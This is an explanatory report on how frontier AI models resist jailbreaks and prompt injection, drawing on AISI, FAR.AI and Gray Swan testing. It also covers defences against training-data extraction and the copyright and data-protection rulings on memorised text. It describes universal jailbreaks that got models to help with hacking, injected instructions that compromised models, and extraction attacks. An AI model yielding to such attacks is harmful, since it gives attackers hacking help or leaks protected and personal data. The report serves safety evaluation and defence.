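The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models for several developers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. But for two models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long in the later model, which the UK government describes as a change from minutes to several hours.

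The improvement is uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, which suggests that safeguards are strongest where developers have concentrated their effort. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models, which is some evidence against both the worry that more capable models are bound to be easier to jailbreak and the hope that they will become safe without further work.

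Jailbreaks that get models to help with hacking have proved difficult to prevent. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over many steps. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* adds that finding the jailbreak took six hours of expert work and that a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying OpenAI's fix.

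OpenAI says in the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model, that it spent over 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on a single chip) searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. This comes from *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of the system card by the security vendor Penligent. The jailbroken model apparently remained about as good at hacking, so these attacks seem to have avoided the loss of ability that Cunningham and colleagues measured. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI reported, but AISI found more in each round, so fixing the known jailbreaks evidently left others to be found.

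A July 2026 test, reported in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), seems to contradict this. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, used more than 60 publicly documented techniques to build 1,500 attacks, which it ran on each of four models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on over three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biology or hacking.

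| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |

GPT-5.6 Sol passed FAR.AI's test because that test was easier than AISI's. FAR.AI used known techniques and describes its standard as a minimum, while AISI's experts could invent new techniques. OpenAI had also fixed some weaknesses before the launch. The $14,200 is only the cost of an unsuccessful search, so it doesn't indicate whether a successful attack would have cost $15,000 or $1 million.

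More importantly, Anthropic and OpenAI had blocked basic attacks that still worked hundreds of times on models from xAI and Google, so a malicious user whom one company refuses can try another.

Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't guarantee resistance to prompt injection, or the reverse. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests models for AI developers, launched a public tracker of safety risks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, instructions hidden in outside material compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases within 15 attacks, the best result, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3%. The Gemini model is newer than the one FAR.AI tested, so Google may also have improved its safeguards against jailbreaks. In the tracker's tests, protection against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained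 pressure, as one would expect when each new attempt is another chance to succeed. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's own model scored poorly, which is mildly reassuring about the tracker's independence.

Outsiders who find a jailbreak may have trouble getting it fixed. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report one, and that companies dispute how serious a finding is and set their own deadlines. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has dealt with this himself and has an interest in companies taking such reports seriously.

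### Rating a jailbreak

The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework is meant to settle some of those disputes. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains its four scores, each from 0 to 3:

- Capability gain is 0 if the attacker could do as well with existing tools, and 3 if the jailbroken model performs like one without safeguards.
- Capability scope is 0 if the jailbreak works for one specific action or target, and 3 if it works across at least two unrelated kinds of hacking.
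- Ease of deployment is 0 if an expert has to steer the model throughout, and 3 if a novice can start an attack that then runs by itself.
- Ease of discovery is 0 if finding the jailbreak takes a great deal of money or special access, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. As in Anthropic's earlier proposal, a jailbreak that adds no capability counts for little, whatever its other scores, and the baseline for measuring added capability changes as other tools improve.

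The framework would distinguish between jailbreaks that a success rate counts the same. The jailbreaks AISI found for GPT-5.6 would presumably score high on capability gain, because the model kept its abilities, and low on ease of discovery, because experts had to work for hours. An old persona prompt that got a weak model to describe a common virus would score low on capability gain and high on ease of discovery.

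For now this is mostly potential. Version 1.0 covers only hacking and is open for comments until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet. It also rates individual jailbreaks, so you can't use it to compare how well two models resist them. Anthropic's proposal lets assessors raise a jailbreak's final level above the calculated one, for example if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but never lower it.

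### Where a defence against extraction can act

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, define the training data an attacker can extract from a model $M$ as

$$E(M) = \{\, d \in D_{\text{train}} : \text{sim}(M(p), d) > \tau \text{ for some } p \in P \,\}$$

This extends extractable memorisation to include close copies. A training text $d$ counts as extractable if at least one of the attacker's prompts $P$ gets an answer from the model whose similarity to $d$ is above a threshold $\tau$.

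Each defence changes a different part of this definition. Removing duplicates changes the training data, $D_{\text{train}}$. Differential privacy changes how the developer trains $M$ on that data, and unlearning changes $M$ after training. A filter blocks some of the model's answers without changing the model. Refusal training and the patch for repeated tokens only make certain prompts fail.

### Removing duplicates

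Language models are much more likely to reproduce a passage that occurs many times in their training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generate a sequence with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. Removing nine of the ten copies could therefore reduce how often a model generates the sequence by far more than a factor of ten.

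In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues removed repeated passages as well as repeated documents from training data. One widely used dataset had contained the same 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times. Models trained on the cleaned data produced memorised text about a tenth as often and were no worse at predicting new text.

Deduplicating the training data probably gives the most benefit for the effort of any defence, since the developer does the work once and may get a better model. Its effectiveness depends heavily on how thorough the developer is, as the deduplicated versions of Pythia showed. Popular novels are especially hard to deduplicate. Fans quote a famous scene at different lengths, with typing errors and comments in between, and a program that removed every trace of it would also remove reviews and discussions that the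 developer wants to keep.

Even perfect deduplication leaves one copy, and a large model can memorise some texts from very few.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single example. A training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

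$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the less the result can depend on whether the example was in the training data. The definition is not specific to any attack, so unlike the other defences, it offers a guarantee that also holds against prompts nobody has thought of yet, and even against fine-tuning by someone who has the parameters but not the data.

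Suppose one document contains a random four-digit code. A model that never trained on the document has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the code. If $\varepsilon$ is 2 and $\delta$ is small enough to ignore, training on the document can multiply that chance by at most $e^2$, raising it to about 7.4 in 10,000.

If ten documents contain the code, the exponent is ten times as large. The limit is then $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times the original chance, which is too high to offer any protection for a four-digit code. Differential privacy therefore protects text that appears once or twice but does little for text that appears widely on the web. Removing duplicates helps with such repeated text, so the two methods work well together.

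The usual training method, from Abadi and colleagues (2016), modifies each step of ordinary training. Let $g_i$ be the change that example $i$ in a batch of $B$ would make to the parameters. The method shortens any $g_i$ that is longer than a limit $C$, adds them up, and adds random noise:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

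No example can contribute more than $C$, so noise of a similar size, scaled by $\sigma$, can hide whether that example was in the training data. The noise also hides rare facts that the developer wanted the model to learn. Larger batches reduce this problem but need more computing.

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way from the start, with $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google detected no memorisation when it prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data. But VaultGemma performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier, which few companies would accept in a leading product. The method seems more practical for fine-tuning on a small set of sensitive records, such as medical notes, after ordinary training on public text.

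### Unlearning

Developers may want to remove a text from a trained model, for instance because its owner objects. Retraining without the text would work but takes as much computation as the original training. Unlearning is an attempt to reach a similar result with a small amount of further training. One simple version reverses the usual training adjustments for the unwanted text, making its tokens less likely, while also training on other material to preserve the model's general ability.

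In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) trained a small Llama 2 model to continue passages about Harry Potter as a model never trained on the books would. After about an hour of this training on one GPU, the model no longer seemed able to recall the books, and its scores on standard tests had barely changed.

It is hard to tell whether unlearning has removed text from a model or only made it harder to reach. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rounded the parameters of models that had undergone unlearning to four bits each, a common way to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general ability, the models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after. The researchers attribute this to the methods changing the parameters so slightly that rounding often produces the same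 values as it would have without unlearning.

Fine-tuning is another good test of unlearning, since it brought back much of the wording that assistant training had hidden in Llama 3.1 405B. If an unlearned model still did no better on the text after fine-tuning than a model that had never trained on it, that would be reasonable evidence that unlearning had removed the text.

### Filters against recitation

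A recitation filter compares a model's output with a collection of protected text and blocks matches. It can work even if the model has memorised a great deal. The simplest kind looks for any run of, say, 50 tokens that also appears in the collection.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues tested such a filter in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). It checked every token during generation and made the model choose another whenever the next would complete a match with training text. This stopped all exact copying by design, but the output still contained close copies. When the filter rejected a token, the model could pick a near-synonym or a different punctuation mark and then continue the memorised passage.

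A filter that blocks only exact 50-token matches can let through text that is 98% the same as the original, if every 50th token differs. The filter itself can push the model into making these small changes, so no clever attacker is needed. The researchers also found that a filter in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, let through memorised code with superficial differences.

A filter that tolerates small differences would catch more but also raise more false alarms. Licences, Bible verses and famous speeches occur in thousands of legitimate documents, and a student who asks about a line from *Hamlet* needs the model to quote it. The company also has to search a huge collection quickly enough not to delay the answer.

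Newer tests, such as Cooper and colleagues' work on OLMo 2, confirm that exact matching misses many close copies. Google's filter didn't stop Ahmed and colleagues from extracting most of a Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Public tests of the newest models provide little evidence about this kind of extraction, because none of the five areas on FAR.AI's leaderboard covers recitation.

An operator can use the same kind of filter to protect a system prompt, and has the advantage of knowing exactly what text to look for. A translation or paraphrase of the prompt would still get past the filter.

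### The measures compared

| Measure | What it protects | Cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-hierarchy training | Instructions | Some refusals of harmless requests | Robustness rose by up to 63% in Wallace and colleagues' tests |
| Refusal training | Forbidden content | Some refusals of harmless requests | Stops most plain requests, but only 14% of jailbreak attempts in Sharma and colleagues' test |
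| Input and output classifiers | Forbidden content on chosen topics | About 1% more computing; 0.05% of requests refused | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
| Removing duplicates | Memorised text with many copies | One-off processing of the data | About a tenth as much memorised output |
| Differential privacy | Memorised text with few copies | A large loss of quality | A mathematical guarantee; no memorisation detected in VaultGemma |
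| Unlearning | Chosen memorised text | Little computing; possible loss of related knowledge | Recall falls, but often returns when the parameters change slightly |
| Exact-match filter | Memorised text and instructions | Searching a large collection; blocked quotations | Stops exact copies and misses close ones |

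## What do copyright and data protection law make of extracted text?

When a jailbreak gets a model to output part of a novel, a court may have to decide whether the model's parameters already contained a copy of the novel. If they did, the developer may have infringed copyright even if no user ever sees the text. The court may also have to decide who is responsible for the output, since the user had to manipulate the model to get it.

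Data protection authorities face similar questions about names and phone numbers, but the burden of proof falls on the company if it calls its model anonymous. It has to show that people are unlikely to get personal data out of the model, whereas in a copyright case the owner has to show that somebody copied the work.

### Is memorised text a copy?

The clearest ruling that a model's parameters can contain a copy of training text comes from Germany. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs and won in November 2025 at the Munich Regional Court (LG München I). According to PwC's *LG München*, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the models' outputs and found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be chance. It concluded that the parameters embodied the lyrics in a form the models could reproduce, and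 that this counts as reproduction under copyright law.

German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. According to the headnotes to LG München I (2025), this exception covers copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but not copies made by training the model, because training does more than prepare for the analysis. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reports that the court granted an injunction, ordered disclosure and left damages for later, and calls some of the court's reasoning unconvincing.

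The same court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, in a case against the music generator Suno over six well-known songs. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* (2026), the court held that unlicensed training infringes copyright if the model reproduces the works in response to relatively simple prompts. The order in LG München I (2026) also forbids Suno to copy the songs in the United States for training.

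The High Court in London reached the opposite result in November 2025, in Getty Images v. Stability AI. Getty, a photo agency, had sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It dropped its claims about training because there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its claims about outputs. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had dealt in an "infringing copy" by offering the model in Britain. As Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) explains, the judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an infringing copy, but she found that Stable Diffusion did not contain or store the works it was trained on.

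The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. In Munich, GEMA had outputs that matched the lyrics, while the London judge found that the model before her stored none of the works. A claimant who could extract near-exact copies of particular photographs from a model would have a much better argument in London, although British and EU copyright law may still diverge.

The best argument that parameters are not a copy rests on how training works. OpenAI argues in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed against a group of authors in New York, that the model stores no particular excerpt during pre-training. Instead, each excerpt is used to make small adjustments to parameters that also serve for everything else the model writes. Nobody can identify the part of the model that is a given lyric. A rule that treats the whole model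 as a copy would therefore give the owner of one lyric power over a system that consists almost entirely of other things.

But the brief also acknowledges that a model may encode a specific passage that appears hundreds of times in its training data, and may then continue it verbatim. OpenAI calls this highly atypical, but how often memorisation happens matters little for a passage that the model has memorised. A compressed music file is also only numbers until a program decodes it, and American law defines copies broadly enough to include anything from which a machine can reproduce the work. This seems the stronger argument for text that a model can recite at length, but it is weaker for a passage that would appear once in a billion attempts. No court has yet said how likely a recitation must be for the model to count as a copy.

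### American rulings without much extraction

In the United States, the copying may be fair use even if a court finds that the model contains a copy. The court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, decided in California in June 2025, Judge William Alsup assumed the authors were right that the trained models retained compressed copies of their books, but still held that the training was fair use. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave infringing copies to users, and Alsup wrote that they would have a different case if it did. He ruled separately against Anthropic for storing pirated books. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement that September, so a higher court is unlikely to review the ruling on training.

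Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta. Even prompts designed to make Meta's Llama models reproduce the plaintiffs' books had produced no more than about 50 words from any one book. Llama 3.1 70B later proved to have memorised almost nothing of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, so the evidence might have been different with more heavily memorised books.

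Chhabria was more interested in a different harm, that machine-written books might flood the market and reduce sales of the originals. A model can cause this harm without reproducing any of their text. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026), he also described the record before him as thin.

According to OpenAI's brief, these are the only two courts to have ruled on the use of copyrighted books to pre-train language models. Neither had to decide how the law treats a model that outputs a whole book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in tests that began in August 2025, about two months after the rulings.

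### Did the user make the copy?

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, using examples of ChatGPT output that copied its articles. Two months later, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss several of the claims and said the newspaper had used "deceptive prompts" to get that output, according to The Verge's *OpenAI claims the Times cheated to get ChatGPT to regurgitate articles*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI was still trying to obtain the prompts behind one exhibit and to question the consultant who had worked on it.

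OpenAI has since supported this argument with data. In its brief against the news publishers (2026), which has the same title and date as its brief against the authors, OpenAI reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles. He found 24 cases of verbatim copying, a rate of 0.00012%. The publishers' own experts found rates no higher than that, and the longest passage either side identified was 43 words.

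Deliberate attempts to extract text produced more of it. OpenAI's expert sent over 9,400 adversarial prompts about 19 articles and extracted 2.3% of their content on average. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, including on non-public models and with settings that ordinary ChatGPT users can't change. By OpenAI's account, they extracted parts of under 2.6% of the articles, with an average of under 4.4% of the text of each. In the authors' case, an expert sent 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of which gave the model a passage from a book and told it to continue verbatim. His longest result was 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the novel.

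The strongest form of OpenAI's case is that extraction does not harm the market for newspapers, since nobody cancels a subscription because an expert with millions of prompts can recover pieces of a 1970s article. OpenAI also points out that in an earlier lawsuit over Google's book search, an appeals court found fair use even though experts had extracted 16% of a book from the short snippets Google displayed.

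The publishers' claims cover more than 10.8 million articles, so even 1% of them would be over 100,000. An average of 4% could mean that every article leaked a sentence or two, or that one in 25 leaked completely and the others hardly at all. The rate in ordinary conversations is low, but OpenAI says that over a billion people use its models. If each had one conversation and the sample were representative, about 1,200 of those conversations would copy one of these publishers' articles.

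The publishers dispute that the sample is representative. In The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026), they accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, replacing millions of the logs they had asked for, and telling the court that it couldn't search its data when it had already done so. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations and to find that the full logs would have shown substantial copying. These are allegations, and the motion was still pending in early September 2026.

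The date of the conversations also matters, because OpenAI later added a filter against recitation. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million logs from before the filter. Those logs should give a better idea of how often the model recited protected text when only its training restrained it.

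OpenAI says in its brief against the authors that the filter is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that checks whether a sequence belongs to a stored collection. It sometimes reports a false match but never misses a stored sequence. OpenAI filled it only with sequences that were more prone to recitation in its internal tests, because checking every output against all the training data wasn't feasible. The company presents the filter, along with its refusal training and removal of duplicates, as proof that it never meant to reproduce anyone's work. These measures are reasonable evidence of intent, but a developer only needs such a filter if its model can recite protected text.

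In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let key parts of the publishers' case against OpenAI continue, because their examples and "widely publicized" reports of infringement made it plausible that ChatGPT's users were infringing copyright (IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025)). At that stage he had to decide only whether the claims were plausible, and he has not ruled on whether elaborate prompting excuses OpenAI.

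Much of this dispute comes from using one kind of evidence for two purposes. Millions of adversarial prompts are a good way to find out what a model has memorised, because a prompt can't draw out wording that is neither in the prompt nor in the model. Chat logs are worse for that purpose but better for finding out what ordinary users receive. OpenAI therefore makes a fair point in its footnote that any particular infringing output would need a separate legal analysis, but the publishers can also fairly use extraction to show copying inside the model.

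The Munich court has come closest to setting a rule about jailbreaks. It held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics because the company controlled the process that produced them. According to the headnotes, control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but not through simple prompts like GEMA's.

Under that rule, a researcher who sends thousands of altered requests until GPT-4.1 begins reproducing a novel would probably be responsible for the output, but someone who simply asks for a song's lyrics would not. The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT is harder to classify, since it would be odd to say that users who didn't know they were getting training data had provoked a copy.

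Holding the user responsible for the output would also leave the rest of the Munich judgment in place. If the model's parameters contain a reproduction, the developer made it during training, and the jailbreak only revealed it.

### The state of the cases

| Case | Is there a copy in the model? | Evidence of extraction | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Judge assumed so, and found the training fair | No claim that users received copies | Settled in September 2025 |
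| Kadrey v. Meta | Did not decide the case | About 50 words at most | Meta won on fair use in June 2025 |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Yes, for nine lyrics | Simple prompts | OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court |
| GEMA v. Suno | Yes | Relatively simple prompts | First judgment on 31 July 2026 |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | No | Getty dropped its claims about outputs | Getty's appeal pending in May 2026 |
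| News publishers and authors v. OpenAI | Undecided | Rare in chat logs, more with adversarial prompts | Motions for judgment without a trial pending |

None of the European judgments in the table is a settled precedent. OpenAI filed its appeal against GEMA in early December 2025, and the Swiss law firm MME (2026) thinks the case could eventually reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that the judge herself gave Getty permission to appeal in London. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, her order makes clear that she did not rule on Getty's abandoned claims of direct copying. *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the appeal as pending.

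A related Hungarian case, Like Company v. Google, is already before the EU's highest court. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich court expected it to clarify some of the same questions. But according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, the Advocate General, who advises the EU court, considered a chatbot that retrieves press articles in real time and found that doing so may infringe publishers' rights. (The tracker dates his opinion to 3 November 2026, while Google's lawyers at Hengeler Mueller had announced it for 3 September.) Retrieved text is in the model's context, so a ruling on it may not settle how the law treats text in the parameters.

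In New York, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers all asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on 4 September 2026. The authors asked for partial summary judgment (Authors Guild, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, 2026). For now, the publishers seek judgment on outputs against Microsoft alone, because they think the same claim against OpenAI won't be ready until the judge decides on sanctions. The US government has sided with OpenAI on fair use, warning that misunderstanding the doctrine would hold back scientific progress and American prosperity (United States, 2026). The parties had earlier asked to finish their written arguments by 6 November, which makes a decision in 2026 less likely, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties ask for 3 week extension in OpenAI MDL litigation* (2026).

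### When is a model anonymous?

The GDPR, the European data protection law, covers information about identifiable people and exempts anonymous information. If a model trained on personal data is anonymous, a company can store and share it without following the GDPR. Otherwise, the company needs a legal basis to store or share it, and people whose data is in the model may have rights over that data, such as the right to have it erased.

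*Opinion 28/2024* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, rejects the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous and tells authorities to decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood must be insignificant that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods, or obtain such data through queries, "intentionally or not". Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

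The anonymity test is hard to pass because a model must meet it for every person in the training data. Clyde & Co's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2025) gives the example of a public figure, whose data may be easier to identify and could be enough to stop the whole model from counting as anonymous.

The assessment also depends on whether an authority considers each person separately or all of them together. Suppose a model has memorised the phone numbers of 100,000 people, and an attack has a one in a million chance of exposing each number, independently of the others. The risk to any one person looks insignificant, but the chance that the attack exposes at least one number is about 9.5%.

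### Are published jailbreaks "reasonably likely" means?

No court or authority appears to have decided this. According to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, a developer has to show with evidence that attacks can't extract personal data from the model. Attacks are therefore clearly relevant, but it is harder to say which ones people are reasonably likely to use.

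The EDPB's test draws on Breyer, a 2016 judgment of the EU's highest court about whether a website's records of visitors' IP addresses were personal data. The court held that a means of identifying someone is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice.

A developer could argue from this that jailbreaks don't count. An attacker has to break the terms of service, may need thousands of attempts, and often can't choose whose data comes out, and the developer can block a published method. If every attack a researcher might devise counted, hardly any large model could be anonymous, and a case-by-case test would have little purpose.

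The opposing argument is stronger for attacks that are cheap and public. The repeated-word attack cost $200, needed no special skill once published, and often produced personal data. Breaking a company's terms is not the same as breaking the law. The EDPB's phrase "intentionally or not" also covers attackers who can't choose a victim.

If a developer blocks a jailbreak and its simple variations, the jailbreak may no longer count as a means that users of a production model are likely to use. Blocking doesn't work for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

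The developer of a production model also has its parameters, and the test for anonymity includes the means that the developer is reasonably likely to use. Developers routinely test their models for memorised text, which counts against the argument that they have no reason to attack their own models. Safety training that only hides personal data from customers is therefore a weak basis for calling a model anonymous.

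Anonymity is difficult to prove because a different attack may succeed where one has failed. An authority that tested ChatGPT before the repeated-word attack was known could have accepted the model as anonymous. The publication of that one short prompt would then have made the decision wrong, even though the model had not changed.
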